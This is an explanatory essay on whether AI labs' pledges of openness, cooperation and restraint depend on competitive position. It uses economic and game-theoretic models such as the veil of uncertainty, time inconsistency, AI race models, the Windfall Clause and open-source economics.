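# AI lab pledges made before the lab knew whether it would lead or trail

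## Pledges, competitive position and the rival explanations

OpenAI promised openness in 2015, when it was a newcomer, and closed off its work as it rose to the front of the field. Meta chose to release its AI models for free while it trailed the leaders.

Together, the two histories suggest that AI developers give technology away while it is worth little and stop once it is worth a lot. That may be right, but at least three other explanations are worth considering, and the record is more complicated. Meta turned to a closed model in April 2026, then returned to open releases in August with a small one. In October it released the weights of a much larger model, with conditions, as Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

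An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that a developer tunes in training and that then turn a user's input into an answer. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so few organisations try. The most capable models at a given time make up the frontier. A developer at the frontier is a leader, and one measurably behind it is a trailing developer. A pledge is a developer's public statement that it will act in a certain way, whether or not the statement is legally binding.

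### Openness, cooperation and restraint

OpenAI made an openness pledge, a promise to give outsiders access to its work, in its founding announcement of December 2015. It said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share its patents, "if any", with the world. The pledge was softer than its later reputation suggests, because it encouraged publication without requiring it and listed papers, blog posts and code but not the weights of trained models.

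In a cooperation pledge, a developer promises to work with others, including rivals. The best-known example is the assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. Under the clause, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

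In a restraint pledge, a developer promises not to build or release something unless certain conditions hold. Meta's internal framework for severe risks sets thresholds that a model must meet before release, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open met them. OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to avoiding harm and undue concentration of power, but this commitment is so broad that it is hard to say what would break it.

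These pledges become hard to keep at different points in a race. Openness is easy for a developer with nothing to sell but a large sacrifice for a leader. The assist clause requires nothing of OpenAI while it leads, because only a rival's nearer success can trigger it. Restraint tends to burden the leader first, since its models reach a dangerous level before anyone else's, but it can also hurt a trailing developer that can't fall further behind and still compete. Taking the lead could therefore explain why a lab would drop a promise of openness, but it would hardly explain dropping the assist clause.

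### Degrees of openness

A developer can open some parts of its work and keep others closed. It can publish research, which teaches others the method, although *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that what firms publish alongside a new model typically has too little detail for anyone to replicate the model. It can publish the code that runs a finished model or the code that trains one, which reveals more. It can release the weights, so that others can download, run and adapt the model. It can also release the training data, which hardly any large company does.

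The licence determines what people may do with all this. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) scores licences from 0 to 5 on questions such as whether they allow research, commercial use and modification. A score of 0 or 1 means highly restrictive, and 5 means no restrictions. A single company can license its models differently. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a "permissive" licence, as Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Two months later it released the much larger Muse Spark Open under what it called "limited commercial terms".

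Researchers have ranked the ways of releasing a model from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an application, paid access through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale with seven levels. The fifth covers open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, and only the two levels above it add training code and data. Here, a closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's own products or paid access.

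Strictly, open source means release under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the work. Companies often use the term for open weights, which is a much weaker standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

A developer can keep part of an openness pledge, for example by releasing a model's weights but hiding its training methods, so "kept" and "broken" are blunt verdicts. A developer that withholds both has departed much further from the pledge, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates this practice, at OpenAI and much of the industry, from the language model GPT-3 onwards. Developers cannot take back weights they have already released, so a change of policy affects only later models.

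### How far ahead, and by what measure

Competitive position means how far a developer's best model is ahead of or behind the best rival model, in capability and in sales. Analysts usually measure capability with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests), and they often convert index scores into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grew each day that Moonshot released nothing better.

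The measures differ more than such exact figures suggest, partly because they test different skills. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models at four months since January 2026 on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap on cyber skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

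Even for general ability, the estimated lag between open and closed models depends on the choice of tests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* rates DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, matches DeepSeek V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and estimates a lag of 9.8 months.

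Small gaps in index scores may not be meaningful. In spring 2026, Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, but the uncertainty ranges around both scores span more than ten points and mostly overlap. The index alone is not enough to establish that Meta trailed OpenAI at that time.

Ranking by sales or usage can give yet another order. Mozilla notes that the top four models on one leading index were closed at the start of September 2026. But in August, open-weight models took eight of the top ten places by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. High volume doesn't necessarily mean high revenue, since open models are often cheap, and OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Revenue may be the more useful measure for studying pledges, because labs are tempted to close a model largely so they can sell access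 to it.

A lab may also expect to reach a position quite different from the one it holds. OpenAI had almost no competitive position in 2015, but its founders cared where it would end up. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes an early email in which Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build advanced AI first. OpenAI's founding announcement said it hoped to grow into a leading institution, and its 2018 Charter said it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI made its pledges intending to lead, without knowing whether it would.

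Outsiders learn late even where a lab stands now. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. A lab that knows it has a much better model in training may become less open months before any public ranking shows its lead. This makes the role of position hard to test, because people can explain any change of course afterwards by citing an expectation that nobody observed. Expectations should count as evidence only where emails, plans or spending from the time document them.

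### Four explanations

The **position explanation** holds that developers keep or drop pledges according to their competitive position. A trailing developer gains users and outside improvements by giving its model away, and puts pressure on the leader's prices. Once it leads, giving its model away helps its rivals. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. The better a developer's starting model, the more it generally prefers to keep the model closed, because it can sell access. They cite Google's practice of releasing weaker open models beside strong closed ones as an example. But their formal model includes no rival developer. The developer's choice depends on how good its product is, not on whether it leads, so the result only partly supports the position explanation.

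The **principle explanation** is that developers act on stable values whatever their competitive position. Solaiman found that large companies with powerful systems tended to be closed, while organisations founded on openness tended to be open. This fits the explanation, but the two groups also differed in size and in what they had to sell. Public statements of principle are weaker evidence. In his August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for distributing advanced AI broadly. He also defended distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, by arguing that anyone may learn from what they can observe. He may well believe this, but a company with the weaker model would also want it to be true.

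The **danger explanation** is that developers close or restrict models because more capable models are riskier to release. Users can strip the safeguards from open weights, and no one can recall the weights once they are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk.

The danger explanation and the position explanation make much the same predictions if developers judge a model by its marginal risk rather than its total danger. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of biological know-how. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, according to *Toward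 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), so the release added little marginal risk. By the same standard, a trailing developer may release nearly anything, because equivalents are already public, and only the leader has to hold back.

According to the **capital explanation**, developers drop pledges because the cost of computing forces them to earn revenue. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that startups rarely open their models because they sell access to them, while big companies have other services. For a big company, an AI model can be a complement, meaning that offering it cheaply makes the company's other products more valuable. Free models may do this for advertising or cloud computing. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) likewise concludes that small firms with few related products prefer to keep their models closed for immediate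 revenue.

The table applies the four explanations to a developer that has made an openness pledge. "Danger" in it means total danger.

| Explanation | The lab catches up with the frontier | The lab falls behind | The lab leads with a harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Closes its best models | Opens again, or stays open | Keeps the model closed |
| Principle | Stays open | Stays open | Releases the model |
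| Danger | Closes only if the new models are more dangerous | Stays closed if its models are still dangerous | Releases the model |
| Capital | Closes if it lives on selling access; can stay open if another business pays | Stays closed while it needs the revenue; can open if another business pays | Closes what it needs to sell; can release the rest |

### Telling them apart

A lab that trains a much better model usually ends up with a stronger competitive position, a riskier and more valuable product, and a larger computing bill, all at the same time. *Open Sourcing GPTs* describes major firms that began to restrict and charge for access to their language models while voicing concern about the dangers of releasing them. The safety and commercial motives may both have been real, but the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

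OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss is consistent with several rival explanations, so this episode alone can't settle which is right. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model that scored about nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. If competitive position explains the choice, OpenAI would have been willing to give away gpt-oss because it was no longer the company's best model. The danger explanation fits because the release carried low marginal risk, and the capital explanation fits because OpenAI kept the product that earns the money closed. Someone inclined to trust the company could see the release as a partial return to its founding promise.

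Comparisons across companies have a further problem, because closing its models may help a lab take the lead rather than result from it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real revenue brings in further investment. If so, labs that close early can afford the next, larger model, and labs that stay open out of conviction may never reach the frontier. The leaders would then be mostly closed even if no lab had changed its mind about openness after taking the lead. Following one lab over time gives better evidence, especially when the order of events is clear.

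A lab's competitive lead and the danger of its models usually go together, so the two explanations are easiest to tell apart when they do not. If a lab falls behind while its own models grow more dangerous, the position explanation predicts that it will release its models openly. The danger explanation predicts that it will not, provided no equally dangerous model is already public. Cyber skills offer a possible test, because open-weight models trail further there than in general ability.

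If a leading lab keeps a harmless but saleable model closed, danger cannot be the reason. A company with large profits from another business could afford to stay open after reaching the frontier, so its choice would help separate the effect of leading from the effect of needing capital. A lab like Moonshot can also come close to the frontier without spending as much as the leader. In Epoch AI's data, its open-weight Kimi K2.5 is within two points of GPT-5 and used roughly a tenth of the training computation, though the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

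Comparing a lab's different pledges also helps to distinguish the explanations. A developer that closes its models because it fears they are dangerous should keep its restraint pledges, or tighten them, as its models improve. If it stops publishing for stated safety reasons while loosening its own limits because a rival is gaining, the danger explanation becomes less plausible. The evidence that counts for the principle explanation is a pledge that a lab kept when doing so was expensive, as when a leading lab openly releases a model it could have sold.

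## Models of promising before the outcome of a race is known

Economists have long argued that people agree on rules more easily before they know who will benefit from them. If so, a lab could have selfish reasons both to make a pledge early in a race and to drop it after taking the lead.

### The veil of uncertainty

The idea goes back to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which Buchanan and Tullock asked how self-interested people could agree unanimously on a constitution. Their answer depends on how long a constitution lasts. People voting on a single tax know whether they will pay it, but people choosing the rule for all future votes can't tell how often they will lose, so they have a reason to pick a rule they could accept either way. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Brennan and Buchanan added that this "veil of uncertainty" thickens the longer a rule will last and the more cases it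 covers.

The people behind this veil still know their own talents, wealth and tastes, and they act in their own interest. Two better-known thought experiments remove much more of this knowledge. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who chooses between societies knowing they have an equal chance of becoming any member of the one they choose. He concluded that this person would pick the society with the highest average welfare. The philosopher John Rawls went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties behind his "veil of ignorance" know nothing about their personal characteristics or their social and historical circumstances.

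Harsanyi and Rawls used their veils to work out what would be fair. Buchanan and Tullock also used theirs to describe what real people might agree to, which depends on how uncertain those people are. An AI lab knows its own staff, budget and latest results and can make a decent guess at its rivals', so it is at best behind the thin veil.

### Two labs and a sharing pledge

Suppose two labs are racing to build a valuable AI system. If neither shares its work, the leader gets 100 and the trailing lab gets 0. If both pledged to share and both keep the pledge, the leader gets 70 and the trailing lab gets 40. Sharing raises the total from 100 to 110 but reduces the leader's payoff by 30.

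A lab that puts its chance of leading at p will sign if

70p + 40(1 − p) ≥ 100p,

which means that p must be at most 4/7, or about 0.57. Its rival has a chance of 1 − p and does the same sum, so both labs sign only if p lies between 0.43 and 0.57. In an even race, each lab expects 55 with the pledge and 50 without it. At p = 0.6 the favourite expects 58 with the pledge and 60 without it, so it refuses, although its rival would have gained 12.

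In this example, therefore, both labs sign only if they are almost level. The range of p at which they sign would be wider if they disliked risk. A lab that values each outcome by its square root, a common way of modelling caution, will sign at any p up to 0.79. Optimism narrows the range. If two evenly matched labs each believe they have a 60% chance of leading, neither signs, and each gives up an expected gain of 5.

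The labs would also not need the veil if they could pay each other. The pledge always adds 10 to their combined payoff, so even a lab that is certain to lead would keep sharing in return for a payment of more than 30, and its rival would gain by paying anything less than 40. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a similar deal, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for coming first are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A visible gap can therefore help an agreement as well as hinder it.

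Research on environmental treaties is similarly mixed. Oran Young argued in the 1980s that states may bargain more constructively when they can't tell how a treaty will affect them, and Carsten Helm later applied the idea to acid rain. Na and Shin (1998) supported it with a model in which countries form larger coalitions if they negotiate before learning how much each will gain from cutting pollution. Kolstad (2007) found that uncertainty about how harmful the pollution is for everyone tends to make coalitions smaller. These results are compatible because countries that don't know which of them will gain are in similar positions, whereas not knowing whether there is much to gain weakens the case for signing. Early AI labs faced both kinds of uncertainty.

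### A pledge that only one lab makes

OpenAI's founding promise of openness did not commit its rivals to do the same, so the more relevant case is a lab that promises, alone, to share its work if it leads. If sharing again lowers a leader's payoff by 30, and a trailing lab loses nothing by the promise, then a lab with probability p of leading has an expected loss of 30p. For an underdog with p = 0.1, that loss is 3, so the promise is worth making if it brings in recruits, donations or trust worth more than 3.

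A pledge might be worth making for the recruits alone. AI researchers are expensive, and a lab without Google's money has to offer them something besides money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits, cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

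If the underdog wins, the recruits have already joined and the donors have already paid. Keeping the promise then costs the lab 30, ten times what it expected when it promised.

This makes an underdog's pledge weak evidence of principle. Suppose two labs each have a 10% chance of leading, and one believes in openness while the other cares only about money. If the pledge brings in 5, both will make it, so an outsider can't tell from the pledge which is which. If their chance of leading were 60%, an enforceable pledge would cost 18, and only a lab that valued openness itself at 13 or more would sign. An unenforceable pledge wouldn't separate them even then, because a lab that plans to break its word loses nothing by making it. Underdogs may still be sincere, but sincere and insincere labs can behave alike until one of them is winning.

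The sums are different for OpenAI's assist clause, because an underdog that made that promise had more reason to expect to be called on.

The sharing pledge holds only if the leader expects to lose more than 30 by breaking it. The penalty could be a fine, a wave of resignations or a loss of trust, but the leader will discount it by the chance of escaping it. If courts punish half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 60. If they punish fewer than 30%, even taking the leader's entire 100 would not be enough.

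An underdog has little reason to refuse such a penalty. It will never incur the penalty if it keeps its promise, and its expected loss from keeping the promise is still only 3. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a pledge's terms than from its existence. A lab that declines to bind itself when it would give up almost nothing by doing so may want to keep its options open. It might also worry that sharing will turn out to be dangerous, but it could write an exception for danger into the pledge.

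### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the general form of this problem. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the planner makes it, but the planner will want to abandon it later even though nothing unexpected has happened. Patents are one of their examples. A government wants inventors to expect protection so that they invest in research. Once the inventions exist, the government would do better to cancel the patents and let everyone use them. Inventors who foresee this won't invest, so the government needs a rule that it can't revise at will.

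A lab can be tempted to break a sincere promise even if its values haven't changed. The promise was useful because people would respond to it, and by the time it falls due they already have. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that nobody needs economics to explain complaints about a greedy despot, or about a society whose members want different things. The surprise was that the same problem also arises in a society of identical households.

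However, not every broken pledge is a case of time inconsistency. A lab may have planned from the start to share its work while it trailed and to stop once it led. When it stops, it is following that plan, and it has kept its word unless it hid the condition and so misled people. A lab may also stop because new information has changed its best plan, for example evidence that its models are more dangerous than it had thought.

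When a lab closes its models, outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart without records from the time of the pledge. An internal plan to close the models later would suggest that the lab foresaw the change. An attempt to make the pledge binding would suggest that the lab meant it and feared being tempted to break it.

### Races with known and unknown positions

Labs that know where they stand may also take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e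 if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all have the same chance of winning and all choose s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, also up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so it is more careful when its lead is larger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks.

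Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in each race. Neither of the other two conditions is always safer than the other. With less enmity, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves.

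This model doesn't include promises, so it can't show that not knowing the ranking makes labs keep their pledges. But it implies that labs give up the least by being careful when nobody knows the ranking yet, which is a reason to expect cautious-sounding pledges from all sorts of labs in the early years.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

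exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that know nothing about capabilities again take no more risk than states that know only their own. When both sides know everything, they may find that they are far apart and take fewer risks, or that they are close and cut corners. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that.

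The historical cases are illustrations chosen to fit the model, so they can't test it, but one concerns openness. Physicists in several countries published major nuclear fission results in open journals while a bomb was a remote prospect. American scientists began to conceal their work only around 1940, when success started to look closer. If AI follows the same pattern, labs should become more secretive once success looks close, whether they are leading or trailing, which the position explanation does not predict.

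Another of their cases shows that a competitor's beliefs about its position can matter more than its actual position. In the late 1950s the United States thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

In these models each side chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two profit-maximising firms change speed at any moment while watching each other's progress. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms sign no agreement. If the risk is low, lasting restraint breaks down because either firm would do better to race. If the risk is moderate, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and the outcome depends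 on what each firm expects of the other. If the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

In the restrained equilibrium, a leader may slow down and let its rival catch up, because a rival that has drawn level has a reason to slow down too. If the rival will race regardless, the leader does better to keep racing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader facing such a rival earns 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level. The difference is only 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will race.

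Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can hide their newest models for a time. At moderate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but they studied a different kind of ignorance. Their teams don't know how good they are themselves, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms know their own abilities but can't see whether their rival is cheating. For pledges, this means uncertainty about who will win may help labs make a promise, while secrecy about what they are doing makes it harder to keep.

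### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a pledge to be made before anyone knows who will win. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental advance in AI could produce them. In *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) explain that they want the contract in force before any firm has a serious prospect of earning such profits.

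The illustrative schedule in "The Windfall Clause" works like an income tax, but with brackets set as shares of gross world product (the world economy's total output). A firm gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

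The economics are the same as for the one-sided pledge, but the sums are larger. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, in 2010 dollars, and so owes about $488 billion that year and every year afterwards. They suppose that in 2019 the firm saw a 1% chance of this and discounted future costs at 10% a year. On those assumptions, the expected cost of signing was about $649 million. A big firm could afford that amount, which is around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015, but a single year's payment would be some 750 times the expected cost.

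The price is low largely because the payments would not start for 41 years. By the same method, a 1% chance of the same payments starting in ten years would cost about $17 billion, and a 10% chance about $170 billion. A firm could therefore become unwilling to sign well before it takes the lead, as soon as it starts to think that someone will win fairly soon and that it might be the winner.

O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign. They suggest reading a signature as evidence that the firm does not expect to win in the near future, since managers have a duty to their shareholders and should be less willing to sign as their odds improve. This is close to the argument about the underdog's pledge, though O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to sign.

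The low expected cost also helps make the Clause legal. American courts judge a corporate decision by what managers could expect when they made it. The 2019 version of the proposal compares the Clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options were reasonable pay when the company was valued at around $100 million, although he later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax.

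In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) adapt the model of Armstrong and colleagues to examine whether firms would want to stay in an agreement to share winnings after learning their positions in the race. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every firm signs. Sharing the winnings makes losing less bad, which reduces the effective enmity between firms and leads them to take more care. Bova and colleagues compare an early clause, which firms sign before they know anyone's capability, with a late one, which they sign with full information. They find that firms often have more reason to join late than early, and conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw from an early clause.

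That conclusion is too optimistic about leaders. By Bova and colleagues' analysis, a firm far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gets no benefit from it and still has to give up part of its prize. In the example they call typical, with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the leader is at least that far ahead 56% of the time. They set such leaders aside when they say that an acceptable late clause always exists if firms don't mind the donations too much. The clause remains attractive to a leader in a close race, who would otherwise have to cut corners on safety. A leader that is already safe would stay in only out of principle or because a court made it.

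Relying on a court may not work either. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a firm owing such sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe, threaten or outspend anyone trying to collect. Their design includes some protection. Small payments due before a real windfall would get firms used to complying and make it hard for them to deny later that they had meant to be bound. The organisations that distribute the money could also own part of the firm. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, an essay on English law, still argues that courts lack a satisfactory remedy if a developer breaches the contract. Nobody has yet shown where the penalty above 30 in the worked example would come from.

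### Were real labs behind a veil?

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that the case of complete ignorance in their model was close to reality. They wrote that AI researchers had a clear idea of their own resources but did not know how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it. By that standard, OpenAI in 2015 knew fairly little about whether it would lead or trail.

But a lab can know very little about a race and still have a view about the favourite. OpenAI's founders worried about Google because it looked likely to win. If they had put their own chance at 10%, a mutual sharing pledge in the worked example would have had an expected value of 43 for OpenAI, against 10 without it. Google would have expected 67 with the pledge and 90 without it, so it would have refused. That leaves the one-sided pledge, which is the kind OpenAI made. OpenAI may have had no co-signatories for other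 reasons, since competition law discourages some agreements between rivals and OpenAI may never have asked, but the model does predict that the underdog will pledge alone when both sides think they know who is ahead.

The stakes may have been harder to judge than the odds. The lab in the example knows that a leader who shares will lose 30. In 2015 nobody could say how much a leading AI model would earn or cost to train. A lab might have judged its chances correctly and promised in good faith, willing to lose 30, then found that it would lose 3,000. If it then broke the promise, it would be because it had misjudged the stakes, which is closer to learning something new than to time inconsistency.

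Finally, Brennan and Buchanan's point about lasting rules applies poorly to the labs. People can't foresee their interests over the life of a constitution because they expect to be bound by it for a long time. A lab that can drop a pledge whenever it likes only has to foresee its interests for as long as it means to keep the pledge, and over a few years it may be able to do that quite well.

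## Economic models of when a developer gives its work away

The leading lab in the sharing example lost 30 by opening its work and got nothing back. Real companies, however, often give away software they could have sold, and many profit from it. If AI labs can also profit from openness, a lab could keep an openness pledge for years without sacrificing anything, then drop it when openness stops being profitable.

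### Reasons to give a product away

When developers give their work away for commercial reasons, they usually do it to sell more of a complementary product. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, compare this strategy to giving away razors to sell blades. Red Hat sold support for Linux, a free operating system, so it earned more as Linux spread. Intel would gain if Linux replaced Microsoft's Windows, because people buy more processors when the software that runs on them is free.

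Lerner and Tirole argue that a company profits from releasing its own code only if the release raises its profit on another product by more than it could have earned by selling the code. A company has few sales to lose if it is too small to compete or if the leader is about to drive it out of the market, so they expected such companies to be the most tempted to release their code. This resembles the position explanation, except that the trailing company also needs another product to sell.

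A company may also give its work away so that outsiders will improve it. Iron companies in Britain's Cleveland district shared designs for blast furnaces in the nineteenth century, and each learned from the others' trials. Netscape hoped for similar help in 1998, when it released part of its web browser's code, but at first outside developers contributed only about two dozen postings. Lerner and Tirole suspected that Netscape had released the code too late, after its own programmers had done most of the interesting work. They also thought outsiders might not trust a company to keep the code public. Netscape had held back much of the browser and initially wanted a licence that would let it put outsiders' work into closed products.

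People will put more work into a model if they expect its successors to be open too. An AI lab that wants outside help therefore has a commercial reason to pledge openness, and even to make the pledge binding.

Openness also helps with hiring. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers build their reputations by publishing. A lab that wants to hire the best researchers therefore has a reason to let them publish, whatever it thinks of openness. This explains open research better than open weights, because a researcher can publish a paper about a model that nobody else can download.

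Giving a product away can weaken a supplier or make the product a standard. Lerner and Tirole suggest that Oracle might adapt its databases to Linux to depend less on Sun, which sold a competing operating system. A company that buys a lot of AI could likewise release a free model to push down the leader's prices. If outside developers then build their tools around that model, the company can use those tools without adapting them.

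### When release pays

Suppose that releasing a model raises a lab's profit elsewhere by C, costs it R by helping its rivals, and costs it S in lost sales. The lab gains from release if

C − R > S.

| Lab | Complement gain (C) | Cost of helping rivals (R) | Lost sales (S) | Result of release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing lab | 30 | 5 | 20 | +5 | Opens |
| Leader | 30 | 5 | 100 | −75 | Closes |
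| Trailing lab, small complement | 5 | 5 | 20 | −20 | Closes |
| Leader, small complement | 5 | 5 | 100 | −100 | Closes |
| Leader, large complement | 110 | 5 | 100 | +5 | Opens |

A profit-seeking lab that trails its rivals will open its models only if it also has a complement, meaning a business that benefits from free models, such as Meta's advertising. If the complement is large, the lab may keep its models open even when it leads.

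R probably rises as a lab moves up, because every rival learns something from a leader's release, while the leader learns little from a trailing lab's. If another company releases a free model nearly as good as the leader's, the leader's sales might drop from 100 to 20 even though its own model hasn't changed. With a complement gain of 30, it would then do better to open its model. A lab's sales depend largely on how much better its model is than the best free one, and a lab can be well ahead of the free models without being first overall.

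### Publishing in a patent race

Economists have also studied firms that give away knowledge during a race. An invention must be new and not obvious to be patented, so a firm can publish its research to narrow or block a rival's patent.

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, work out when a trailing firm gains from doing this. Let x be the value of the patent, a the fraction of that value that survives publication, and v what the trailing firm can earn from the products that publication leaves free for anyone to make. If its chance of overtaking the leader is q, it should publish when

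v > q(1 − a)x.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, publication would reduce its value to 40, and v is 10. Publishing brings the trailing firm 10 and costs it 60 times its chance of winning, so it should publish only if that chance is below one in six. A firm that still has a good chance of winning should not publish, because it would be reducing the value of a patent it might win.

Lichtman and colleagues expected that trailing firms would rarely publish to block a leader's patent. A firm with some hope of winning would rather keep quiet. If its rival had already made the invention, publishing usually couldn't block the patent, because American law at the time favoured the first inventor and allowed a year after publication to apply. The two firms might also prefer a deal in which the leader pays the trailing firm not to publish, but they would have trouble agreeing on a price, and competition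 law might forbid it.

Firms that still want the patent may have another reason to publish. In *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, Baker and Mezzetti (2005) argue that disclosure prolongs the race by raising the standard an invention has to meet. That should help a firm that needs time to catch up.

A leader can gain by publishing if this makes its rival give up. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning a patent worth 100, and its rival has a 30% chance and must spend 25 to finish. The rival's expected prize is 30, so it carries on. If the leader publishes enough to cut the patent's value to 80, the rival's expected prize falls to 24 and it quits. If the leader's chance then rises to 90%, its expected prize grows from 60 to 72. Publishing may also discourage the rival by revealing how far ahead the leader is.

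Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, find that how much a firm reveals also depends on the size of its advance. In their model, a firm privately discovers a cheaper way to make a product and decides how much of the method to reveal. Revealing more convinces a competitor that the firm has low costs, so the competitor plans to produce less, but it also makes copying easier. When the law protects inventions poorly, the firm fully discloses small advances and protects very large ones mainly by secrecy. Ford revealed a great deal about its moving assembly line, and Anton and Yao suggest that it did so partly to show competitors how cheaply it could build cars.

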